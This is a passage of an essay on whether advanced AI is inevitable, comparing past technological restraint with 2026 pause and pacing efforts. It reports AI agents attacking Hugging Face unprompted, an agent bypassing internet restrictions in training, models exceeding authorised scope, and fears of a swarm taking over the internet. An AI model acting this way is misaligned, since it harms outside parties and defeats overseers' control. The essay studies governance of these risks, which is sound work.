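Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, wrote that discoveries are inevitable only under "certain, still poorly identified, conditions". He noted that historians know who solved a problem but usually don't know how many others tried and failed. He warned that if funders supported only one or two teams, a discovery could become anything but inevitable, at least for a time.

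Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each team working on a problem has a 1 per cent chance of solving it in any given year. With ten teams, the chance that somebody solves it within 20 years is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. With two teams, it is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33 per cent. The discovery would look inevitable in the first case and unlikely in the second, although the problem is equally hard in both. Merton warned funders against cutting research that seemed to duplicate other work, but someone who wanted to delay a dangerous technology could make those cuts deliberately.

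### How often people rediscover an idea

To find out how common multiples are, researchers must also count the discoveries that only one person made. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* brings together several attempts. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 63 per cent said somebody had beaten them to a result at least once in their careers, but the answers imply that this happens to only about 2.5 per cent of projects. Structural biology allows a better count, because nearly everyone who works out the shape of a protein submits it to the same database before publishing. More than one team had independently worked on 2.9 per cent of the proteins. Disputes at the American patent office suggest a much lower rate for inventions, about 0.02 per cent.

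Clancy uses these figures to estimate how likely an idea would be to stay unpublished if the first team gave up. If somebody else has a 2 to 3 per cent chance of publishing the idea each year, the chance that nobody does within 20 years is between 54 and 67 per cent. So most ordinary ideas might stay undiscovered for decades if their authors abandoned them.

Ideas that look important in advance attract more people, so they are more likely to be rediscovered. The group of similar proteins with the most submissions had almost 50 times as many as the median group. If an important idea has a 10 per cent chance of being rediscovered each year, as Clancy assumes, the chance that nobody finds it in 20 years falls to 12 per cent. He compares knowledge to a tree whose trunk would grow in much the same way whoever was working on it, while the branches and twigs could easily have been different.

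This is better support for the inevitability claim about AI than the list of 148, since few ideas have looked more important in advance than AI. But important ideas are hard to miss only because so many people look for them, and governments could reduce the number of people looking.

### Societies that took different paths

If technology has only one path, even societies with little contact should end up with similar tools. Barnett and colleagues gave the Aztecs as an example. The researcher Matthijs Maas has collected counterexamples, such as Cahokia, a complex and powerful society in North America that had no writing.

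A determinist can object that early societies are poor evidence about modern ones. The version of this objection that Maas takes most seriously in *No True Scotland* counts only the technologies that led to the Industrial Revolution. He quotes a later essay in which Heilbroner wrote that capitalism acts as an "economic force field", so that technical change followed a more predictable course in nineteenth-century America than in ancient China or Rome. Maas replies that historians still disagree about whether the Industrial Revolution needed cheap coal, a large population, the printing press or a culture of improvement. Until they agree, nobody can say which earlier technologies led to it.

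He also warns that the evidence is incomplete, because ruins don't show everything a civilisation achieved. In the second century the Kushan, in what is now Pakistan, built wooden towers at least 400 feet tall, but lightning eventually burned them down.

Maas is right that nobody should exclude early societies by definition, but his reply does not refute Heilbroner's point about markets. A society with few merchants and no rival manufacturers could ignore a useful machine for reasons that would not hold back a modern company for long.

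Clancy has more recent examples that avoid this problem. During the First World War, scientists' citations to work from the other side fell by 85 per cent, and the subjects they studied moved further apart each year. In the Cold War, American and Soviet mathematicians developed different specialities. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on one problem for 20 years when he learned that Soviet scientists had worked extensively on problems of that kind. These were industrial societies in intense competition, and their research still diverged. However, both Cold War blocs also built hydrogen bombs and long-range missiles, so they diverged much more over the branches of Clancy's tree than over its trunk, and advanced AI looks more like part of the trunk.

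### Technologies that people did without

Maas has also made a list of technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built. He counted about 160 candidate cases, many of which he had yet to examine closely. He describes some of them in *Paths Untaken*, a 2022 essay on Verfassungsblog.

Many of the delays on the list happened without anyone weighing up the technology and deciding against it, so they are not examples of restraint. People had woven cloth for about five thousand years before anyone introduced the flying shuttle in 1733. English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. These cases do show that a feasible invention can arrive very late, which weakens any claim to know when one will arrive.

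In other cases, people did decide against a technology, but its value was doubtful. Edward Teller proposed a nuclear weapon of 10 gigatons, about 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, and the American government never built it. It is hard to think of a use for such a large bomb. The United States also abandoned nuclear-powered aircraft, which were expensive as well as dangerous. Maas says American drivers turned away from electric cars early in the twentieth century partly because petrol cars seemed more masculine, but the poor range of early batteries may have mattered at least as much.

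Maas accepts that people often dropped a technology because they thought it would not work, would cost too much or would duplicate something they already had. He finds only a few cases in which they seem to have acted out of concern about risk, treaties, their reputation or public opinion. But he warns against assuming that any technology a government gives up could never have worked. That assumption would let a determinist explain away every counterexample. Drago made a similar complaint about "decisive" advantages. Maas concludes that people have shown more restraint than one would predict from their rational interests, and often more than their contemporaries expected. The best tests of this are cases in which the technology clearly worked or somebody badly wanted it.

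### A pause in genetic engineering

By 1973 biologists could join DNA from different species and get bacteria to copy it. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment with this recombinant DNA. One would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would have put DNA from animal viruses, some of which cause cancer, into bacteria. The letter had no legal force, but other scientists seem to have complied.

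In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed that most recombinant DNA research could go ahead with precautions that matched the danger, such as using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research in the United States, issued rules in 1976 and began to relax them within a few years. By 1982 patients could buy human insulin made by bacteria.

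Scientists delayed most of these experiments for well under two years and afterwards only regulated them. They had strong reasons to proceed, because careers and, before long, fortunes depended on the technique. But each of them lost little by pausing briefly while their competitors paused too. This is an example of people governing a technology without stopping it, and it suggests that a competitive field can accept a delay if everyone expects it to end soon.

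The moratorium restrained scientists who published their results and depended on public money, but not governments that worked in secret. In the same years the Soviet Union was expanding a biological weapons programme that later used genetic engineering, although it had signed a treaty against such weapons.

### The treaty against weather warfare

From 1967 to 1972 the American military seeded clouds over the Ho Chi Minh Trail, hoping to lengthen the rainy season and wash out North Vietnam's supply routes. Journalists exposed the operation, and the Senate held hearings. In 1976 the United Nations General Assembly approved a treaty banning the hostile use of techniques that change the environment, if the effects are widespread, long-lasting or severe. The treaty came into force two years later.

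The weather warfare flights over Vietnam stopped four years before the United Nations approved a treaty against it. The treaty can therefore at most have discouraged governments from starting again, although the Verfassungsblog essay credits treaties with ending such programmes. No country has openly resumed weather warfare in about half a century, which makes this one of the longest-lasting cases of restraint.

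The treaty against using weather modification in war is one of the easiest cases of restraint. Nobody could say with confidence how much extra rain cloud-seeding aircraft had caused, so armies gave up very little. The treaty stopped military use of the technology but not its development. Governments still seed clouds to bring rain to farms and reservoirs, and a country that can do this has some of the equipment it would need to break the treaty.

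### Nuclear weapons

States had a much stronger incentive to acquire nuclear weapons. In March 1963 President Kennedy said he feared there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. More than sixty years later there are nine: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

Kennedy qualified his forecast with the words "unless we are successful", so it was not simply wrong. Governments then spent decades trying to prevent what he had forecast. Under a treaty that came into force in 1970, most countries promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepted inspections. The United States promised to defend its allies and pressed South Korea and Taiwan to end their programmes. South Africa built six bombs and later dismantled them. Maas counts between 31 and 38 countries that considered or started nuclear weapons programmes,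 and says most of them abandoned the effort.

Barnett and colleagues treat nuclear weapons as evidence that people can't refuse a technology that gives an overwhelming military advantage. History supports this claim for the first bombs, which the United States built during a world war and the Soviet Union copied within four years, but not for their later spread, because dozens of countries with the money and skill to build one have gone without.

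Many of the countries that decided against building nuclear weapons had a partial substitute. West Germany and Japan could rely on American weapons for protection, so they gave up less than it seems. A similar arrangement for AI might let countries use powerful systems, or share the income from them, in exchange for not building their own. That could reduce the number of developers, but someone would still have the technology.

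Nuclear weapons are therefore a fairly good example of the combined view. Nobody prevented their development, but governments slowed their spread a great deal. Whether governments have kept the risk at an acceptable level is harder to say. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, which is more than enough for a nuclear war, and in 1983 avoiding one depended partly on the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judging correctly that a missile warning was a false alarm.

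### Cloned and edited children

Scientists in Scotland announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell, and a Chinese team announced in 2018 that it had cloned monkeys with a similar method. Many countries have banned cloning people. The United States has no nationwide law against it, although its drug regulator claims the power to prevent it. Nobody has produced good evidence of a cloned child in the almost thirty years since Dolly was announced.

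Human cloning has been delayed for a long time, and so far completely, but the incentive to pursue it was weak. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, and few parents would accept that failure rate for a cloned child, who would offer them little that an ordinary child would not. Barnett and colleagues reasonably argue that cloning people would take a very long time to give any country an advantage.

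Germline editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in a way its descendants can inherit, has more obvious uses because it could prevent some inherited diseases. It became much easier after 2012, when scientists developed the editing tool CRISPR. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to use it to create a child before the safety questions were settled and there was broad agreement in society. Three years later the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

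The agreement failed as an absolute ban because a small team was enough to break it. It has done better at delaying general use, since other scientists condemned He Jiankui and clinics did not rush to copy him. The breach was serious for the children involved but put nobody else in danger, unlike the single breach Bostrom feared with self-copying robots. Gene editing is also easier to do without because parents who carry an inherited disease can usually have doctors test several embryos and choose a healthy one.

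### Mirror life

In the most recent case, scientists have tried to stop a technology before anybody can build it. The proteins in all known living things are made of amino acids of one handedness, meaning one of two mirror-image forms. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form, and its DNA would be reversed too. Immune systems recognise many molecules by their shape, so they might fail to detect a mirror bacterium, which could then infect people, animals and plants that had no good defence.

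In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had hoped to create mirror cells, published a warning in *Science*. They recommended that nobody try to make mirror bacteria, and that funders refuse to pay for such work, unless strong evidence appeared that it would be safe. They thought that making mirror bacteria was probably at least a decade away.

The warning against making mirror bacteria is the kind of case Collingridge's critics hoped for, because people identified a specific danger while it was still easy to change course. The incentive to continue is modest. Mirror-image molecules could be useful as drugs that the body breaks down slowly, but chemists can make them without a living mirror cell. No one has yet had a strong reason to ignore the warning. If mirror bacteria become easy to make in the 2030s, scientists will find out whether a recommendation is enough to prevent their creation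 or whether laws were needed.

### How far AI resembles these cases

Maas writes in Verfassungsblog that people gave up a technology more easily when it needed years of work before anybody could profit, when a single institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. He thinks AI has these features weakly or not at all. A rough comparison with the cases above supports most of this.

| | Military value | Profit | Visibility | Who could do it |
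|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Recombinant DNA in 1974** | Possible, in biological weapons | Large, but still some years away | Low, since it needed only a laboratory | A growing number of laboratories |
| **Weather warfare** | Doubtful | Almost none | Low, since rain looks natural | Countries with suitable aircraft |
| **Nuclear weapons** | Very high | Low | High for tests, lower for secret plants | Dozens of industrial countries |
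| **Cloned or edited children** | Very low | Modest | Low until somebody announces a birth | Many skilled laboratories |
| **Mirror life** | Low, since it could also harm its makers | Modest | Low | Nobody yet |
| **The most advanced AI** | High | Very high | High for data centres, low for what they are doing | A few companies, mostly in two countries |

AI is most like nuclear weapons in its military value and most like recombinant DNA in its profits, and none of the other technologies combined the two. Governments that restricted nuclear weapons did not have to fight an industry that hoped to sell them to businesses around the world, and the biologists who paused experiments in 1974 did not think they were leaving their country defenceless. This is a serious reason to expect restraint to be harder with AI than it was in any of these cases.

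The last two columns are more encouraging. Fewer organisations can train the most advanced AI than could clone an animal, and those that can need buildings that are visible in satellite images. In these respects AI looks more like a nuclear programme than germline editing, where one determined scientist could act unnoticed. But this applies only to training at the frontier, not to models that anyone can already download.

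AI also differs from these technologies in how much people already use it. Nobody was selling recombinant insulin in 1974, and nobody sells mirror bacteria now. Cloud seeding and nuclear power did have useful civilian applications, but the treaties allowed those, and the nuclear treaty even promised to help countries develop them. If AI followed that pattern, governments would be more likely to forbid particular uses, or systems above a certain level of capability, than to take away the models people use at work.

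## What attempts to slow AI development have shown

The first large public campaign to slow AI failed. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on threats to humanity, published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, who founded his own AI company that March. The signatories wanted a pause that outsiders could verify, imposed by governments if the companies did not agree quickly. No leading developer paused and no government stepped in.

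The March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 was a weak test of whether anyone can slow AI, because few of the signatories worked for the companies that would have had to stop. Sam Altman said a few weeks later that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, so it might have been able to agree with little change to its plans. But without inspectors, a promise to pause would have restrained OpenAI without assuring it that its rivals had stopped too.

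Amodei looked back on the idea in September 2026. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the extra time well. The models of the day could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any great extent, so studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is an objection to the usefulness of a pause and leaves open whether one was possible. It also applies better to laboratory research than to law, since legislators could have started drafting rules without a more capable model to study. (They had three more years anyway, and Congress still passed no binding safety law for the most capable models.)

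### Promises to stop if the danger grew

Developers next offered to stop under conditions they would largely define themselves. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became dangerous faster than its safeguards improved. OpenAI published a similar framework in December. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds.

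Such a promise requires almost nothing of a company until the danger arrives, and by then the company may have a great deal to lose by keeping it. OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025 to say that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic removed its own promise in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

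The models of competition predict both changes, and the changes are good evidence against relying on one company's promise. They are much weaker evidence about a rule that binds every company, because nobody has tried such a rule with inspectors and penalties, and the Seoul promises had neither.

Four months after dropping its own promise, Anthropic suggested a global mechanism to slow or even pause AI development. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that the company gave few specifics. Anthropic was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, and said that this "is not inevitable". *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches, dismisses a pledge that depends on every rival as one that nobody will ever have to keep. That may be right, but the conditional offer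 doesn't show bad faith by itself, because a company that would lose by stopping alone and gain by stopping with everyone else would also make one.

### The summer of 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of American AI companies signed an open letter about automated AI research. Their central request, quoted in Fist and Khan's *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, was for the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, and Altman told an interviewer on the same day that pacing might be necessary.

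The employees were asking for much less than the signatories of 2023. They wanted governments to prepare a way of slowing down, which is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than slowing down, and this may be why their employers could agree so readily. But preparing the tools would be pointless if nobody could ever use them, so many of the people who know most about how AI companies work evidently think a slower pace is at least possible.

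That month, during a test of their hacking skills, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its own account, *Path to Astra* (2026).

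In September another agent bypassed a restriction on its internet access during training. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) reported that OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) added that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. Anthropic's models had also broken into outside systems during tests, and the company said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

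So a company in the middle of a race can stop training for weeks, but these companies had strong reasons of their own to stop. An agent that attacks strangers exposes its developer to lawsuits and official investigations, and customers are unlikely to want one that ignores their instructions. Both companies also kept launching products. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra between its two pauses, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September.

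### What Amodei changed his mind about

In January Amodei called even a substantial slowdown "fundamentally untenable", but on 12 September he wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly. He gave as reasons that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation, and that he had seen from the attack on Hugging Face what a badly behaved swarm could do. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

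Amodei's plan has three steps. Each frontier developer would give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, so they could check whether it was keeping its commitments. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Democracies would then try to coordinate with authoritarian states. He thinks that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to study today's models.

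His two reasons, faster progress and a frightening accident, make a slowdown more desirable but do not bear directly on whether it is feasible. They give China no reason to comply and inspectors no better way to check. His January judgement may therefore have been partly about whether the benefits of a slowdown outweighed its drawbacks, even though he expressed it as a limit on what was possible. More charitably, accidents frighten other people too, and by September more than a thousand employees and several rival executives were saying similar things, which made an agreement easier to imagine.

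Amodei (2026) kept part of his January position in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. The last two are reasons not to want a pause, and he would not need them if a pause were simply impossible. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the AI blogger thezvi asks Amodei to say whether a pause would be desirable if every country joined it. Amodei's answer would show how much of his position depends on rivals.

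He now proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, mandatory testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and rules that pace the frontier as a whole. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes the last as "blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" unless safety and security improve too. If that took three years, companies would have to stop at the threshold for three years. This conditional pause closely resembles the promise Anthropic removed from its own policy in February, except that it would also bind Anthropic's competitors.

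Amodei therefore no longer claims that AI development cannot be slowed, only that it cannot be stopped, though his proposed law would make companies stop under some conditions. He also wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which a model would build its successor with no human involvement, so he treats at least one route to more powerful AI as something a government can forbid. He still believes that somebody will eventually build very powerful AI and that democracies cannot safely leave it to others.

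His argument about China has changed less. The Indian Express reports that he does not want American companies to slow down alone while Chinese laboratories are free to advance. He would keep advanced chips from China, widen the American lead over three to five years, and use that lead to negotiate. The first agreements would be narrow, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons, and a shared limit on the pace of development might come later. But he has also warned about the next six to 12 months. If he is right about both timelines, the dangerous period would begin years before the negotiations he hopes for could limit it.

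### Rivals and governments

In *An easy coordination problem?* (April 2026), Grace asked why restraint should be so hard when the people supposedly trapped in the race included Altman, Musk, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. All four said that AI posed a huge danger, and they could simply talk to one another.

In September, Altman agreed that AI companies needed to pace the frontier and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators on the same terms as Anthropic. Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Hassabis also expressed support. But neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. By early December the companies were still announcing their own measures and had no common limit on speed. Antitrust law may explain part of this, since competitors who agree to hold back a product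 can look like a cartel. But no law stops a company from publishing the limit it would accept if the others accepted it too.

Other executives opposed the call for a slowdown, including Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg told AI companies to police themselves without anyone's permission or a cartel.

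The American government refused as well. President Trump's reply, quoted by Alberto in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, was that "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto also quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which described the plan as an attempt to hold China back through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". This criticism has some basis, because Amodei combines an invitation to cooperate with measures to keep China behind. The Chinese government may see an agreement that starts after five more years of American chip controls as a commitment to stay behind the United States.

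Both governments nevertheless accepted some forms of governance. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and can't be enforced in court. Four days earlier, the United States had announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to China and a continuing dialogue between the two countries, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

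These agreements put the combined view into practice. Leaders who refused to consider slowing down were willing to discuss audits and accidents. But an incident channel is useful mainly after something has gone wrong, and an auditor without legal powers cannot stop a model's release. The leaders' readiness to sign shows that some governance is possible under competition, but not that they would accept more burdensome kinds.

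### Evaluators with desks but no authority

The political scientist Dave Karpf objects to letting the developers decide any of this. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) writes that "Nothing about the AI future is inevitable", because regulations change what companies can profitably do. He thinks Amodei is genuinely concerned but puts his commercial ambitions first, since Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public.

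Karpf's best argument is about the evaluators. Amodei compares them with the supervisors who sit inside banks, but the government requires banks to accept those supervisors and can impose heavy fines. Karpf asks who would pay evaluators at an AI company. If they earn as much as the company's staff, the money will probably come from people with a stake in the company. If they earn a fifth as much, the best of them will eventually apply for jobs there. He expects the evaluators to be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron.

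A related exercise gave him some support within two months. Staff from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. METR took no payment for the work and published a judgement that Anthropic might not have welcomed.

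But Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about the acceleration. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a post reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing the causes of the acceleration would show other developers how to go faster. He has a point, but a government inspector could have seen the evidence and acted on it without publishing it.

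By November Amodei agreed with much of Karpf's case. He wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, and he wanted a regulator with the power to block a release. The remaining dispute is whether Anthropic will work for such a law. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes Charlie Bullock of the policy organisation LawAI, who liked Amodei's essay but said the company had so far backed only one federal bill. That bill would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a dangerous model only when it threatened imminent catastrophe. Bullock predicted that Anthropic would keep opposing strong laws, and said it could easily prove him wrong by supporting one.

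Others think even the law in the essay would be too weak. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI until federal rules are in place. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody can reliably tell what a model will be able to do later, so evaluators who test models one at a time could approve dangerous ones. If they are right, the tests are flawed, and giving evaluators more legal power would not be enough to fix them.

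### Whether progress has slowed

Measured progress has not slowed. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. On Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, the best public model rose from 150 in August 2025 to 167 in September 2026, about 16 points a year and close to the trend since 2024.

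The acceleration was sharper inside Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used Anthropic's version of the same index and included unreleased models. Scores on this version had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* adds that METR was confident the acceleration did not come from faster growth in the computing power used for training. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration.

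The estimate is uncertain. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gives 1.4. The index also measures well-specified tasks, which are easier to score than the open-ended judgements that research requires. But even the lowest estimate implies acceleration.

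The pauses may still have had an effect, because progress might have been even faster without them. At 16 points a year, a two-week pause would lower the index by less than one point, which would be hard to detect. Amodei revealed on 30 November that Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. This was the longest announced delay, but METR had finished its work at Anthropic on 29 October and so could not have measured its effect.

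That delay is small compared with the acceleration. If Anthropic works 1.9 times as fast as before but stops completely for six weeks, it still makes as much progress in a year as it used to make in about 1.7 years. To return to the old rate, it would have to stop for nearly 25 weeks a year. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continued, so Anthropic has not stopped completely.

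The proposed speed limit would slow development more if AI becomes much better at building AI. Amodei wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before they use a powerful new model to develop its successors, and Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, with an exemption for safety research. Suppose a developer's progress is proportional to the capability of the best model it may use for research. Without a wait, capability grows at a rate *r*. With a wait of *τ* years, it grows at the lower rate *g* that satisfies *g* = *r*e^(−*gτ*).

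If capability would otherwise double every 12 months, a 90-day wait lengthens the doubling time to about 14 months. If it would otherwise double every three months, the wait lengthens it to nearly five. The rule slows growth most when the danger is greatest, much as Amodei hopes when he compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. But growth remains exponential in both cases, which bears out the claim by Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI that nothing in the essay would stop progress from accelerating dramatically beyond today's rate.

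Altman and Greg Brockman answered within hours with a different proposal, flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. In 2023 they had suggested limiting only how fast AI improved. A lasting limit on capability, unlike a limit on speed, is incompatible with the view that every capability will arrive eventually.

### What restraint has cost

A company's restraint is weak evidence about competition if the company would have done the same without rivals, or if it gave up almost nothing. Anthropic's six-week delay is hard to judge by this standard. Amodei calls the delay very substantial, because the leading American developers are usually within a few months of one another and seldom lead their Chinese rivals by more than six to twelve months. If Anthropic's lead was three months, the delay would have used up about half of it.

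Tech Trenches replies that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the day training starts. In the share prospectus it filed on 26 October, the company had already told investors about a delay of more than a month, which it said was to protect its model weights from theft. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them has the model. Any company would want to guard valuable secrets, so only the part of the delay spent on alignment, the work of making the model behave as people intend, clearly counts as restraint for the public's sake.

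The stock market's reaction is inconclusive. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day Amodei announced the delay, which suggests that investors did not think it very costly, but many index funds had to buy the shares that day for unrelated reasons.

Anthropic's rivals did not match the delay. Google released four models in its Gemini 4 series between the middle of October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, and the Chinese company Moonshot AI published a new one on 4 November. So Anthropic held back alone for at least a few weeks, which a simple model of a race would not predict. But it released two models of its own on 9 November, and the training it postponed would not have produced anything to sell for some time.

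Amodei says Anthropic kept its Mythos model from general release between February and June because of its hacking capabilities, and probably gave up a significant part of a lead of several months. This is the best evidence so far that a developer will sacrifice a commercial advantage for safety. It is also exactly what Anthropic's February 2026 policy allows, since a company can give up part of its lead and still be ahead.

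Developers have therefore held back when they were ahead and when their own models alarmed them, but none has yet clearly let a competitor overtake it for the sake of safety. Anthropic may soon face that choice. Amodei says the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety by January, and its rivals have not promised to wait.

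## What the claim of inevitability does to policy and responsibility

A company deciding whether to hold back a model has to guess what its rivals will do. When a well-known person declares that nobody can stop AI, every such company has another reason to expect its rivals to carry on. The declaration may therefore help make itself true. It can also serve as an excuse, since it is hard to blame anyone for something that was going to happen anyway.

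### How a prediction can come true because people believe it

Merton, the sociologist who studied simultaneous discoveries, coined the phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948. He meant a belief that is false at first but leads people to act in ways that make it true. His example was a sound bank that fails because depositors hear it is about to fail and rush to withdraw their money.

Two AI companies could get into the same position. The table shows what each outcome is worth to a company, in invented units.

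| | The other company waits | The other company builds |
|---|---|---|
| **This company waits** | 3 | 0 |
| **This company builds** | 2 | 1 |

Both companies do best if both wait, but a company that waits while the other builds gets nothing. If a company thinks the other will build with probability *p*, it can expect 3 − 3*p* from waiting and 2 − *p* from building, so building is better when *p* is more than a half.

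Suppose each company at first thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the other will build, so both wait. Then a famous executive announces that nobody will hold back, and each company's estimate rises to 60 per cent. Both now build, and each ends up with a payoff of 1 instead of 3. The executive's prediction came true, but he would be wrong to call the outcome inevitable, because both companies would have waited if he had said nothing.

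If building alone had been worth 4 instead of 2, his speech would have made no difference, because each company would have built even if it had been certain that the other would wait. So a prediction can be self-fulfilling in some races, while in others it would have come true anyway. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, expectations decide the outcome only when the yearly risk of disaster is in a middle range.

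Investors can also help a prediction come true. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, describes promises about a future so distant and vague that nobody can check them now, which sustains excitement for much longer than usual. When companies present that future as unavoidable, investors fear missing it and fund the attempt to build it. This is a plausible account of part of the AI boom, but the paper is theoretical and does not estimate how much investors would have spent without such promises. Investors also had better evidence than promises, because the models kept improving. Belief and money are not always enough to make a prediction come true, either. Facebook renamed itself Meta in 2021 and spent tens of billions of dollars on the metaverse, but most people still do not use it.

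Governments that describe AI as inevitable can commit themselves to it. *The Stories We Govern By* cites a 2022 study by Bareis and Katzenbach of policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. All four governments described AI as inevitable and disruptive. Bareis and Katzenbach argued that this has a "lock-in" effect, because governments that have spent money want a return on it and those that have made promises have to keep them.

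### Inevitability in the Senate

Rachel Leach's *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* looks for the effect of such claims on American lawmakers. She studied recordings of six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with about 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses. She classified the witnesses by the interests they represented, grouped selected statements by theme, and noted what the speakers seemed to take for granted about AI. She found three beliefs that industry witnesses often expressed and senators took up: that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that it is inevitable, and that American companies must lead it for the sake of American values.

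Some witnesses expressed the second belief openly, as Dally did with his genie metaphor, and others only implied it. Sam Altman told the first hearing that OpenAI could either give people time to come to grips with the technology or build a very powerful system in secret and release it all at once. Leach points out that Altman did not include the option of not building it.

She argues that this way of thinking affected how senators saw their own job. Her best example is Senator Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee. When he ruled out a pause at the second hearing, he compared AI to a gold rush with no rules and hardly anybody to enforce them. A lack of rules is an odd reason for a legislator to reject a pause, since legislators can make rules. Blumenthal rejected it even though he thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away.

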